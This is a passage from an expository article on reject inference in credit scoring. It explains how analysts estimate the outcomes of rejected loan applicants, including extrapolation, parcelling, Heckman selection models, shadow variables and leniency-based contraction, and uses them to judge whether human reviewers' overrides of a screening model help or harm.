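In the running example, overriding reduced defaults if more than 9 of the 60 people in the harsh overrides would have defaulted. Suppose these people have scores only a little above the cut-off, and the accepted-only model predicts an average default rate of 8% for them. Extrapolation then gives 60 × 0.08 = 4.8 defaults, so the overrides appear to have caused a net increase of 9 − 4.8 = 4.2 defaults.

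Now suppose a colleague prefers parcelling and doubles the rate to 16%, reasoning that reviewers usually have a reason for turning down an applicant with a good score. This gives 9.6 defaults, so the reviewer appears to have prevented 0.6. The applicants, loans and scores are the same in both analyses. The reviewer appears to prevent defaults at any factor above 1.875, and a factor of 2 is within the normal range. Kozodoi and colleagues tried factors of 1, 2 and 3 in their 2019 experiments.

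| How the analyst fills in the outcomes | Defaults among the 60 harsh overrides | Reviewer's defaults minus the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off, with 75% of all rejected applicants as defaulters | 0 | +9 |
| Reweighting by the model's recommendation alone | 3 | +6 |
| Extrapolation | 4.8 | +4.2 |
| Parcelling with a factor of 2 | 9.6 | −0.6 |
| Parcelling with a factor of 3 | 14.4 | −5.4 |
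| Every rejected applicant as a defaulter | 60 | −51 |

In the first row, the rule labels 75% of the 300 applicants the reviewer rejected as defaulters, but it labels all 60 people in the harsh overrides as repayers. Those 60 have the best scores of the 300, and the rule records the 75 with the best scores as repayers. Using the rule therefore amounts to assuming that the reviewer never caught a bad risk that the model had missed. Self-learning tends towards the same assumption, because the rejected applicants it labels most confidently as repayers are those with the best scores, and these are the people in the harsh overrides.

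### Why the model's labels can't test the reviewer

Apart from the penalties, these estimates assume that people with similar scores are similar risks. The reviewer disagreed with the model on this point, so using the estimates to decide whether the reviewer or the model was right is circular.

This circularity can guarantee that the reviewer appears to do worse than the model. Suppose the model rejects anyone whose predicted default probability is at least t. Every applicant in the harsh overrides has a prediction below t, so if the analyst uses these predictions as outcomes, the imputed default rate h must be below t. Every applicant in the lenient overrides has a prediction of t or more, so if they default as often as predicted, their default rate ℓ is at least t. Then ℓ is greater than h, and the reviewer's calculated default rate is higher than the model's at the same acceptance rate,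 regardless of what the rejected applicants would have done.

The comparison can still favor the reviewer if the applicants she approved against the model's recommendation default less than predicted, because their outcomes are observed. But nothing she knew about the people she rejected can improve her result. A loan officer skilled at spotting bad risks among applicants with good scores would look no better than one who rejected applicants with good scores at random.

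A separate model doesn't solve the problem if the analyst trains it on the same loans and features, because it still lacks the reviewer's private information. Her decisions may also bias its predictions. If she turns away people whose employers are about to close, the borrowers who remain have safer jobs than their files suggest, so a model trained on them will predict too little risk for the people she turned away. New information can help somewhat. For example, if the analyst can find and code the reviewer's notes, the model can use the part of her knowledge that she wrote down.

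A small example in the MathWorks guide shows how a model can appear to do well on labels it generated. MathWorks builds a scorecard from 1,200 accepted applicants and measures its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen defaulter a riskier score than a randomly chosen repayer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the accepted applicants, the AUC is 0.661. MathWorks then adds 161 rejected applicants, labels them with a hard cut-off on the same scorecard, and tests the scorecard on the combined data. The AUC rises to 0.735, although the scorecard hasn't changed. It sorts the rejected applicants perfectly because its own scores determined which of them were labeled defaulters.

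In *AI-BAAM*, Ng, Chu and colleagues (2025) built a scorecard for small-business lending in Malaysia from application forms and bank statements, using 611 loan applicants with known results, 93 of whom had a history of default. The scorecard reached an AUC of 0.806 on the 245 applicants set aside for testing. They then used it to score 264 rejected applicants, whose repayment no one had observed. It rated 256 of them (97%) as high risk, 8 as medium risk and none as low risk.

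This is evidence that the scorecard's ratings mostly matched the decisions people originally made, and therefore that the rejections weren't random. Ng and colleagues conclude that it also validates the scorecard and shows that the rejections rested on genuine credit risk. But the calculation doesn't use repayment, so it isn't evidence that either the ratings or the decisions were right. The count would still be 256 if every one of those businesses would have repaid. The 97% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many approved applicants the scorecard would rate as high-risk, which the analysis of rejected cases doesn't report.

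The result is even less informative about overrides. There were no harsh overrides among the 264 if the scorecard would accept only low-risk applicants, and at most 8 if it would also accept medium-risk ones. If the scorecard had rated 100 of the rejected businesses as low-risk, scoring them again couldn't have shown whether the scorecard or the original decision was wrong.

### Tests on applicants whose outcomes are known

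A few lenders have accepted people they would normally reject, which lets researchers compare the methods' results with actual outcomes. Crook and Banasik used one such sample, of people who applied for a credit product in 1997. The lender occasionally absorbs the cost of accepting nearly everyone to collect data for its models. It also told the researchers whom it would normally have rejected. An account counted as bad if the lender transferred it for debt recovery within 12 months.

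Banasik and Crook built one model from the applicants the lender would normally accept and another from all applicants, then tested both on 4,069 other applicants, including some the lender would normally reject. The accepted-only model had an AUC of 0.7818 and the all-applicant model 0.7837, so even knowing the rejected applicants' outcomes would have added almost nothing. Reweighting lowered the AUC to 0.7765. They suggest this was because the lender's usual standards were loose. It would normally have accepted about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those went bad, so the accepted applicants already provided plenty of information about poor risks.

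To imitate a stricter lender, Crook and Banasik built an acceptance model from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales. In the top fifth, 89% were good payers, against 45% in the bottom fifth. A model built from the top fifth alone had an AUC of 0.782 on all applicants, against 0.805 for a model built from everyone. There was now more to gain from reject inference, but reweighting cut the AUC to 0.737. Extrapolation made almost no difference: the model classified 69.8% of applicants correctly with it and 70.2% without it.

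Most of the strict lender's lost accuracy came from its cut-off. Its model classified 70.2% of applicants correctly when the researchers set the cut-off from the top fifth's own default rate, and 72.6% when they set it from the default rate of all applicants. The model built from everyone classified about 73.5% correctly. The strict lender could therefore rank applicants fairly well, but it set the wrong cut-off because it didn't know the overall default rate. The same problem affects attempts to judge overrides by extrapolation, which also depend on a default rate that the lender doesn't know.

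The second source of evidence is Monedo, a lender formerly called Kreditech, which made small loans to customers in Spain. It approved 1,967 applicants at random, without using its scorecard. Of these, 66% defaulted, against 39% of the 39,579 applicants it had accepted in the ordinary way. According to Kozodoi and colleagues (in the 2024 paper), Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents everyone who applied, then between 73% and 84% of the people it rejected would have defaulted. (The study's other data can't have the same mix of people. Accepted applicants make up 69% of them, so the overall default rate would be only 58% even if every rejected applicant had defaulted.)

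Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards with each method and tested them on the random sample. The last column below gives the average default rate among applicants each scorecard would accept at acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count all of them as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
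| Hard-cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Improved self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The older methods make little difference, and counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter makes results noticeably worse. The improved self-learning method that Kozodoi and colleagues developed lowers the default rate by 1.8 percentage points. That could be valuable to a large lender, but the result comes from a single company with a very high default rate. They describe reject inference as a hard problem with modest potential.

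Kozodoi and colleagues' 2019 experiments on the same random sample help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Most researchers have outcomes only for accepted applicants, so they test reject inference on those. Counting all rejected applicants as defaulters came second of seven methods on that test, but last on the random sample. Kozodoi and colleagues also ranked 28 versions of self-learning by their results on each group. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.0009, so a lender would have done about as well picking a version at random as picking the one with the best results on accepted applicants.

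Neither lender's data can show how well the methods handle real overrides. The decisions in Crook and Banasik's sample came from a fixed rule that nobody overrode, and Monedo's approval process was fully automated. Crook and Banasik partly imitated overriding by giving the acceptance model some information that the default model lacked, such as the time since the applicant's last county court judgment (a court order to pay a debt). But unlike a reviewer's hunch, this information was recorded and entered the model through a fixed formula.

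The 2024 paper comes closer with a simulation. Kozodoi and colleagues generated applicants with three features, hid one from the scorecard, and replaced a growing share of its decisions with ones based on the hidden feature. Their self-learning method beat ignoring the rejected applicants at every share of overrides. Once more than a fifth of decisions were overrides, a Heckman-type model, which estimates the acceptance decision and the outcome together, did even better. The simulation measured how good the resulting scorecard was, but didn't test whether any of the methods could tell a helpful override from a harmful one.

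### Retraining on earlier decisions

Lenders rebuild their scorecards every few years, and each version determines which applicants' outcomes are available to build the next. In another simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues ran 500 rounds in which a lender accepted applicants, learned how their loans turned out and retrained its model. The model improved as data accumulated, but it never performed as well as one trained on the outcomes of all applicants. On average, the default rate among the applicants it accepted was 6 percentage points higher than with that model. Self-learning closed about a quarter of the gap.

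In theory, the result can be much worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a lender that keeps retraining only on accepted applicants can end up with a model arbitrarily far from the one it would reach with everyone's outcomes. This can happen even if applicants don't change their behavior in response to the model.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy drops slightly when lenders train models on applicants who passed earlier screening. Their later paper, *The Illusion of Improvement* (2026), deals with reject inference. PulseAugur's news summary of that paper, *credit scoring models may show false improvements due to evaluation flaws*, reports that flawed evaluation can make credit models seem to improve when they haven't, and that standard ways of testing them may need revising.

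These cycles also affect who gets credit. *Reject Inference* (2025) examines whether the practice amplifies bias or makes lending fairer. It reports that some researchers attribute any benefit to chance, while others consider it good practice that brings moderate gains. The effect on fairness probably depends on the method. Suppose loan officers have been turning down good risks from one part of town. If the lender records everyone they rejected as a defaulter, the next scorecard will wrongly predict that people from that area will default, repeating the officers' mistake. Extrapolation avoids that error, but it relies on the few people from the area who got loans, and they may be unusual.

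A lender that trusts a circular comparison could also make its future data worse. If imputed outcomes suggest that reviewers do harm, it may ban overrides. It will then make no more loans below the cut-off, so it can't learn from experience whether the scorecard is wrong about the people it rejects.

### Improving a scorecard and judging a reviewer

A method can be good for building scorecards but useless for judging overrides. AUC depends only on the order in which a scorecard ranks people, so doubling every predicted default probability, for instance from 8% to 16%, doesn't change it. In the running example, the same doubling for the harsh overrides changes the conclusion about the reviewer from harmful to helpful. The parcelling factor that produces the best scorecard may therefore be wrong for the 60 people in question.

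Scorecard builders can also leave out difficult cases. Kozodoi and colleagues found that labelling a small, carefully chosen set of rejected applicants worked better than labelling all of them, because the harm from bad guesses outweighed the benefit of extra coverage. Someone judging a reviewer can't drop the applicants whose outcomes are hard to predict, because all 60 count toward the result and her judgment may have helped most in the difficult cases.

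The most promising method in the 2024 paper has the same limitation. It estimates how well a scorecard will perform on all applicants by drawing random outcomes for the rejected ones, with probabilities taken from an older score, and averaging over many draws. On Monedo's random sample, this reduced the typical error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Using it to set acceptance rates could raise profit by up to an estimated 5.7 cents per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents for the paper's improved version of self-learning.

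Filling in outcomes from an older score can work for a large and varied group, even though the score is imperfect, because some of its errors cancel out. But in the harsh overrides, a reviewer rejected applicants with good scores, so if she knew anything useful, the score is too optimistic about most of them. Drawing random outcomes from the score a thousand times would then give a very stable estimate of the number of defaults, but it would still be too low.

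## Modelling how applicants were selected

Filling in outcomes from a score assumes that the reviewer knew nothing useful about the people she rejected. Selection models drop that assumption and describe the reviewer's decision and the applicant's repayment with two linked equations. The strength of the link represents how much the reviewer knew that the file doesn't show. The link is hard to estimate because the lender never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid.

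### Two linked equations

Let W be the recorded features that affect the decision and X those that predict default. The model is

D = 1 if Wγ + u > 0

Y\* = 1 if Xβ + e > 0

where γ and β are weights to estimate. The term u stands for everything else that inclined the reviewer towards acceptance, and e for everything else that made default more likely. The usual assumption is that u and e follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ.

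Private information makes ρ differ from zero. When a loan officer hears that an applicant's employer is about to close, u is low because she is inclined to reject, and e is high because the applicant is likely to default. If this happens often, ρ is negative. If she acts on hunches that have nothing to do with repayment, ρ is close to zero. A positive ρ means she tends to favor people who are riskier than their files suggest.

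In a simple example using credit card applications, a script for the statistics program gretl, adapted from work by the economist William Greene, finds a strong negative correlation (ρ) between the unrecorded factors behind bad credit reports and those behind acceptance. The data include credit reports for both accepted and rejected applicants. But a lender judging overrides has to estimate ρ from accepted applicants' repayments alone.

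### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known method in the 1970s for outcomes measured on a scale, such as the amount a lender loses on a loan or the number of months an employee stays. If the outcome is Xβ + e and e has standard deviation σ, the average among accepted applicants is

E[outcome | X, W, D = 1] = Xβ + ρσ λ(Wγ), with λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The correction term λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the average value of u among accepted applicants with those features. It is 0.20 for people with a 90% chance of acceptance and 1.40 for people with a 20% chance, because someone who got a loan despite a low chance of acceptance probably had something in their favor that isn't in the file.

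The same reasoning applies in reverse to harsh overrides. People who were turned down despite a 90% chance of acceptance have an average u of −1.75, so if ρ is negative, the model predicts that they are much riskier than their files suggest.

Nguyen (2016) describes the two steps for credit in *Reject inference in application scorecards*. The analyst first estimates each applicant's chance of acceptance, which is possible because the lender knows every decision, and uses it to calculate λ. The analyst then regresses the outcome on X and λ among accepted applicants. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. If ρσ is zero, there is no selection bias to correct.

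Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) uses a bivariate probit with selection instead. This model estimates both equations together by finding the values of γ, β and ρ that make the observed mix of rejections, repayments and defaults most probable.

### What the correlation means for overrides

Banasik and Crook conclude that such a model can help only if people overrode the old scorecard using information that predicts default and is missing from the new scorecard. If a lender follows its scorecard exactly, u is zero for everyone and there is no correlation to estimate. The model then can't correct anything, even if the old scorecard used a feature that the new one lacks.

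In the running example, suppose the only recorded feature is the model's recommendation. The table shows a bivariate probit's estimates, at different values of ρ, of how many of the 60 people in the harsh overrides would have defaulted.

| ρ | Defaults among the 60 harsh overrides | Reviewer's defaults minus the model's |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1.2 | +7.8 |
| 0 | 3 | +6 |
| −0.2 | 6.3 | +2.7 |
| −0.31 | about 9 | about 0 |
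| −0.5 | 15.4 | −6.4 |

A reviewer with a ρ of −0.2 has useful private information, since the people she turns down are riskier than their files suggest. But her decisions still lead to more defaults than the model's would, because her information isn't good enough to make up for departing from the model's ranking. A negative ρ therefore isn't enough to show that overrides help, and in this example ρ has to be below about −0.31 for them to reduce defaults.

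### A variable that affects only the decision

Every row of that table fits the lender's records equally well, because the model has three unknowns and the records provide only two default rates. The unknowns are ρ and the true default rate of each group. The recorded rates are 5% for accepted applicants above the cut-off and 15% for those below it.

The usual solution is a variable that changes an applicant's chance of acceptance but has no effect on repayment. It belongs in W but not in X, so economists call it an excluded variable. Suppose the reviewer becomes stricter late in the month, when the lender is close to its lending limit. Of the 700 applicants above the cut-off, 350 apply early, and she accepts 340 of them, of whom 20 default. The other 350 apply late, and she accepts 300, of whom 12 default. If the two groups are otherwise alike, being stricter meant rejecting 40 more people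 and having 8 fewer defaults. About 20% of those 40 people would have defaulted, compared with 5% of the people she accepted, so she was turning down the worse risks. (With numbers this small, the difference could also be luck.)

She would have rejected the remaining 20 people in the harsh overrides at any time of the month. No similar applicants got loans, so the model relies on an assumed bell curve to estimate how many would have defaulted. A bivariate probit puts ρ at about −0.56 and estimates that 8 of the 20 would have defaulted. Adding the 8 defaults estimated by comparing actual loans gives 16 of the 60, so half of the total depends on the assumed distribution.

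Without an excluded variable, the correction depends entirely on the assumed distribution. The correction term λ is then a slightly curved function of the same features that predict default. As the acceptance index Wγ rises from −2 to −1, 0 and 1, λ falls from 2.37 to 1.53, 0.80 and 0.29. The analyst has to separate this curvature from any curvature in the true relationship between those features and default. If defaults rise especially fast at low scores for an unrelated reason, the analyst may mistake that for evidence of private information.

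Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, note that a model without further constraints is only weakly identified, meaning that the data provide little information about its parameters. Yes-or-no outcomes make the model even harder to fit. Nguyen cites simulations by David Hand and a co-author in which Heckman's method helped little even though its normality assumption held.

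Good excluded variables are rare in lending because lenders use most of the factors in their decisions to predict repayment. Time at the present address, for example, may still be related to default even if an analyst leaves it out of the default equation. Month-end limits are more plausible choices, as are differences in leniency between reviewers who receive similar applicants.

Outside information can partly replace an excluded variable. In the running example, knowing the default rate of all 1,000 applicants would supply the missing third equation, but dividing the unobserved defaults between the harsh overrides and the other rejected applicants would still depend on the bell curve.

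Balachandar and colleagues used this idea to study breast cancer testing among 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, where only tested women have a result. When their model wasn't given the disease's overall rate, it estimated that risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. Setting the rate at 2% removed this error. Among untested women who had a later follow-up visit, 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The model also suggested that women at high genetic risk received fewer tests than their risk warranted, perhaps because their doctors didn't have the genetic results.

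### Tests on loans and businesses

In *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003) concluded that a bivariate probit may improve accuracy if loan officers have overridden a scoring rule, but they found only a small improvement. Banasik and Crook later tried combining the bivariate probit with augmentation, by which they meant reweighting, using the same sample and imitation lenders as in their earlier tests.

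For the strictest lender, which accepted a fifth of applicants, an ordinary probit model had an AUC of 0.7842 on all applicants. The bivariate probit had an AUC of 0.7844, which fell to 0.7502 when it was combined with augmentation. The combined method classified 56.8% of applicants correctly, compared with 66.6% if every applicant had been classified as a good payer.

Augmentation was a problem because 167 accepted applicants, whom the acceptance model predicted the lender would reject, had to represent 5,157 people. With augmentation, the estimated correlation in the combined model was −0.99, close to the minimum of −1. Without augmentation, it was between −0.01 and −0.10 at every level of strictness, and never statistically distinguishable from zero.

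These near-zero correlations are unsurprising because the imitation lenders followed a formula, and the only "overrides" were cases where the acceptance model failed to reproduce it. Banasik and Crook describe this as a good simulation of arbitrary overrides, but arbitrary overrides contain no private information. The test therefore shows only that the method gains little when overrides contain little private information.

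Chen and Åstebro (2005), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference*, avoid estimating a correlation. They give each rejected applicant an assumed default probability q and add this term to the logistic regression's log-likelihood:

q ln p(x) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p(x))

where p(x) is the new model's predicted default probability. This works like fuzzy augmentation, except that q comes from a separate estimate instead of the model's own predictions, so the coefficients can change.

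Chen and Åstebro estimated q by fitting a straight line to the default rates of accepted applicants in each score band and extending it to the rejected bands. When they had later data, they averaged the result with default rates from the original scorecard's sample.

Chen and Åstebro tested the method on US surveys of small businesses, using 4,589 firms from 1993 and 2,805 from 1998. A firm counted as bad if it had recently been delinquent on a business debt. They built a score from the 1993 data, hid the outcomes of the riskiest firms, and compared the bad rates among firms that each new model would accept. The table gives results for their stricter policy, which hid 38.5% of outcomes in 1993 and 33.3% in 1998.

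| Method | Bad rate, 1993 firms | Bad rate, 1998 firms |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes known | 14.2% | 12.5% |
| Chen and Åstebro's method | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Accepted firms only | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| Augmentation | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| Heckman-type model | 16.3% | 13.0% |

Chen and Åstebro's method recovered most of the lost accuracy in the 1993 data, even though it underestimated the share of rejected firms that were bad. In one rejected band, for example, it assumed 57% were bad when the true figure was 79%. On the 1998 data, it did worse than ignoring the rejected firms. Chen and Åstebro suggest that some of those outcomes were missing at random, which would leave less bias to correct.

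In both years a formula made all the rejections, so there was no private information for any method to find. Chen and Åstebro leave overrides to future research. Their approach could represent a reviewer's knowledge if the analyst raised q for harsh overrides, but the analyst would have to assume the size of the increase, as with the factor in parcelling.

Nguyen's study of a French consumer lender shows how badly Heckman's method can go wrong. The lender had 56,016 loans with known results, of which 2,717 went bad, and 142,571 rejected applications. The correction implied an overall bad rate of 1%. Even allowing for rounding, that would mean at most about 260 rejected applicants were bad risks, or fewer than 1 in 500, compared with about 1 in 20 accepted applicants. Nguyen rejected the result as implausible, but a less extreme error could easily have gone unnoticed.

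### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is the reverse of an excluded variable. It is related to repayment, but not to acceptance once repayment and the other recorded features are held fixed. Balachandar and colleagues similarly assume that a woman's height affects her chance of being tested for cancer only through her risk of having it.

This helps because the lender knows the variable for rejected applicants too. Suppose some applicants have a certain mark on their records, and that it is a valid shadow variable. Among the 640 people whom both the reviewer and the model accepted, 16 of the 32 defaulters (50%) and 152 of the 608 repayers (25%) have the mark. The same percentages should hold among defaulters and repayers in the harsh overrides. If 20 of those 60 people have the mark, and h is the share who would have defaulted, then

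20/60 = 0.50h + 0.25(1 − h)

This gives h = 1/3, so 20 of the 60 would have defaulted and the reviewer did better than the model. If outcomes had been missing at random given the recommendation, we would expect only about 16 people to have had the mark. *Testing Missing At Random Using Instrumental Variables* (Breunig, 2017) develops a formal test based on this kind of variable.

The calculation depends on the mark being much more common among defaulters than among non-defaulters. If the rates are 50% and 25%, finding one more marked person among the 60 raises the estimate by 4 defaults. If they are 26% and 25%, it raises the estimate by 100, which is more than the number of people in the group, so the estimate would be useless even if the assumptions were true.

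### The German bank

*Reject inference in consumer credit scoring with nonignorable missing data* (Bücker, van Kampen and Krämer, 2013) studied this problem at a German bank that had received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. It found that allowing for selection changed the scorecard's coefficients significantly and improved its default forecasts, and concluded that banks shouldn't ignore rejected applicants when building scorecards. An earlier working paper with the same title (Bücker and Krämer, 2011) also proposed a test of whether the missing outcomes can safely be ignored.

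The 2013 study used months at the current address as its shadow variable. This seemed reasonable because, of the 13 characteristics the bank recorded, it was the weakest predictor of acceptance. Bücker reanalyzed the data in 2026 and reproduced the published results almost exactly, but found that months at the address barely predicted default either, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a common standard of 10.

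The original estimate implied that a good risk had 939 times the odds of acceptance of a bad risk with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's new 95% range runs from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times, and at the 99% level there is no lower limit. He cautions that he hasn't established how reliable these ranges are when the shadow variable is weak. But they suggest that the data are consistent both with a bank that knew almost nothing beyond the recorded characteristics and with one that could identify nearly every bad risk. The size of the correction depends on how much the bank knew, so the records don't determine it.

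None of the other characteristics would have worked. Bücker found no clear evidence that four of the 13 separately affected acceptance, but all four predicted default only weakly. Only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, but it was also the third-strongest influence on the bank's decisions. In LendingClub's 2014 data, the credit score affected acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted default.

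The bank had also accepted only 6.5% of new customers, compared with 63.4% of existing ones. Under the published model, reweighting the 4,000 accepted applicants to represent everyone left only as much information as 154 equally weighted applicants would provide, and a better shadow variable wouldn't fix this shortage.

Bücker then tried a more modest approach for existing customers, limiting how much private information the bank could have had. He allowed good risks to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad risks with the same characteristics. Of the nine coefficients that were significant among accepted applicants, only the one for the worst credit bureau class kept a clear sign at the 95% level.

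It is also unclear how much private information the bank used. Bücker treats the outcomes as missing not at random because the bank declined the people it judged most likely to default. But if the bank based those judgments only on the 13 recorded characteristics, there would be no private information to correct for.

Bücker suggests looking for shadow variables in patterns that a scorecard can't represent. For instance, default might be most common at both very low and very high values of some feature, while the scorecard can only fit a straight line. The scorecard must capture none of the pattern, since in his simulations a partly captured pattern was no better than a fully captured one. Policy overrides make the search harder because they can depend on features the score didn't use. A shadow variable for judging overrides would also have to go unnoticed by the reviewer.

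### When a model can support a verdict on overrides

Some researchers have used these models to judge lenders' decisions. In *Bank lending policy, credit scoring and value at risk*, Jacobson and Roszbach fitted one equation for a bank's decision to lend and another for default. They found that the bank's lending wasn't consistent with minimizing default risk, and concluded that the bank was either inefficient or pursuing some other goal. Their conclusion concerns the bank's decisions as a whole. To judge overrides, an analyst also needs the screening model's recommendation for each applicant, so that they can estimate defaults among the harsh overrides.

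The excluded variable has to change decisions about applicants with good scores. If month-end limits only make reviewers stricter with applicants below the cut-off, they provide information only about lenient overrides, and a model with a single ρ then applies the result to harsh overrides too. But reviewers may be better at one kind of override than the other. For example, a loan officer who phones employers may be good at discovering bad news but no better than the model at finding hidden strengths in a weak application.

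The estimate must also be precise enough to distinguish ρ from its break-even value. In Banasik and Crook's test of the strictest lender, with 6,446 applicants and 1,289 loans, the reported significance level implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 in either direction. In the running example, ρ differs by about that much between a reviewer with no private information and one who matches the model.

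Finally, the verdict shouldn't depend mainly on the bell curve. In the month-end example, comparing actual loans accounts for 8 defaults among the harsh overrides, so the reviewer did better than the model if at least 2 of the other 20 people would have defaulted. If the 8 is accurate, it is fairly safe to conclude that the reviewer did better. If the comparison had accounted for only 3, at least 7 of the 20 would have had to default, and another plausible distribution might have reversed the result.

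## Comparing reviewers who receive similar applicants

The month-end example worked because the lender accepted some people early in the month whom it would have rejected later. Differences between reviewers can provide the same kind of evidence. Suppose a lender sends each application to the next loan officer on a rota. Officer A accepts 900 of her 1,000 applicants and officer B accepts 700 of his. If the two groups are alike, some of the people B rejected resemble people A accepted, and A's loans show how such people repay.

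Economists call this quasi-random assignment because an applicant's merits play no part in who reviews the file, though the assignment isn't formally randomized. The comparison supplies outcomes for a comparable group without the bell-curve assumption that selection models need, but it can't show what any particular rejected applicant would have done. It works only if A and B receive similar applicants, differ in how many they accept, and affect repayment only through the decision to accept or reject.

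### Checking that the applicants are similar

The analyst can compare each officer's applicants on features recorded before any decision, such as income, credit score and the amount requested. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each officer, because the accepted applicants will differ if one officer is stricter.

Small gaps are normal. If 10% of A's applicants and 12% of B's have a past bankruptcy, the difference could easily be chance, since a fair lottery would produce a gap at least that big about 15% of the time. An analyst who checks 20 features should expect one of them to fail a test at the usual 5% level even if the rota is fair. A better method is to combine the features into a predicted default rate for each applicant, then see whether the officers' averages differ by more than they do when a computer shuffles the officers' names among the files.

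Officers also work at different times and places. Someone who works on Saturdays may see more self-employed applicants, so the analyst should compare officers at the same branch on the same days.

Reviewers whose applicants are similar on recorded features may still receive applicants who differ on unrecorded ones, so it matters how the lender assigns files in practice. Customers may be able to ask for a particular officer, or a supervisor may pass awkward files to the most experienced one. That officer could then look unusually strict, or have an unusually high default rate, because of the files she receives. At a lender with a gray zone, the comparison covers only borderline applications, because reviewers see no others.

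### Checking that acceptance rates really differ

With 1,000 applicants each, the difference between A's 90% and B's 70% is far too large to be luck. Chance can produce a gap that large when caseloads are smaller. Suppose 40 officers each review 50 files, and all of them would accept 80% in the long run. The highest acceptance rate among them will probably be about 92% and the lowest about 68%.

To check whether officers differ in leniency, the analyst can split each officer's files at random into two halves. If the officers who accept the most people in one half also do so in the other, the differences are probably not due to chance. The analyst can also use one half to identify the lenient officers and the other to measure how the loans they approved turn out.

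### Effects of the reviewer after acceptance

The third condition often fails in lending. A may accept more people than B because she offers them smaller loans, which are easier to repay. She may also phone borrowers who miss a payment, while B leaves that to the collections department. Her loans then don't show whether the applicants B rejected would have repaid if B had accepted them.

The same problem arises when managers supervise the people they hire. If a lenient manager's recruits stay for years, she may have chosen well, or she may be a good boss. The condition is more plausible where recruiters work through a shared queue and new employees go to other managers, as long as the recruiters have no say in those assignments.

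No test can fully confirm this condition, but some can show that it fails. The analyst can compare the loan amounts, interest rates and follow-up that similar borrowers receive from each officer. The analyst can also compare default rates among applicants whose scores are so good that A and B both accept almost all of them, since selection can hardly explain a difference there. If A's borrowers default at 2% and B's at 4%, and the groups are large, the officers are probably doing something different after acceptance. Similar default rates would be weaker evidence that the condition holds, because a follow-up call may make little difference to strong borrowers but a lot to weak ones.

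### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences in reviewers' leniency to compare them with a screening model. The method is called contraction because it shrinks a lenient reviewer's set of acceptances to the size of a stricter reviewer's.

The analyst starts with the 900 people A accepted, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 200 with the highest risk predicted by the model. That leaves 700 loans for A's 1,000 applicants, the same acceptance rate as B's. The analyst then counts the defaults among those 700 loans and compares them with B's.

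| Who chose the loans | Loans per 1,000 applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 72 |
| A, then the model removes the 200 riskiest | 700 | 32 |
| B | 700 | 42 |

The 200 loans the model removed include 40 defaults. B also made 200 fewer loans than A, but had only 30 fewer defaults. At this acceptance rate, using the model to tighten A's standards therefore produced 10 fewer defaults than B's own choices. The analyst can repeat the calculation for any reviewer stricter than A.

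The comparison uses B's actual default rate, so nobody has to guess how a rejected applicant would have repaid. B's private information isn't a problem either, because that rate already reflects whatever he knew.

The analyst should train the model on other loans, since a model trained on A's defaults would identify them too easily. With 700 loans on each side, the margin of error for the difference is about 16 defaults, so a gap of 10 could be due to chance. The same rates in a sample ten times as large would be strong evidence of a real difference.

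The comparison also depends on what A does after making a loan. If her phone calls prevent a quarter of defaults, the contracted group would have had about 43 defaults without them instead of 32. The calls would then account for all of the model's apparent advantage over B.

### The model gets help from the lenient reviewer

Contraction tests the model only on the applicants left after A has rejected 100 people. It doesn't test the model working alone, which might have accepted some of those 100.

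Suppose 60 of the people A rejected have scores among the best 700 of her 1,000 applicants. If the model made every decision, it would accept those 60 along with 640 of the people A accepted. The contraction exercise replaces those 60 with the next 60 people on the model's list, of whom, say, 6 defaulted. The other 640 loans account for the remaining 26 defaults.

The model alone would therefore have had 26 defaults plus any among the 60 people A turned down. If 16 of those people would have defaulted, the model would have tied with B at 42 defaults. If 20 would have defaulted, the model would have had 46 defaults, and B would have done better. The true number is unknown because those 60 people are A's harsh overrides.

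Treating the 32 defaults as the model's own result means assuming the model would also reject everyone A rejected. This may be a reasonable approximation if A rejects only hopeless cases, but it is much less reasonable if she makes many harsh overrides, which is when a lender would most like to know whether overrides help.

A lender could still have reviewers with A's standards reject people first, then let the model choose among the rest. On these figures, that would do better than leaving the whole decision to someone like B, but the result does not justify removing A.

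### Bail judges in New York

*The Selective Labels Problem* applied contraction to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The best-known application came later, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied bail in New York City. Judges there decide whom to release by predicting who would fail to appear in court. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) consider this task very difficult even for experienced judges.

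Kleinberg and colleagues had 758,027 cases from November 2008 to November 2013. They set some aside for a final test and worked with the other 554,689. Judges had released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

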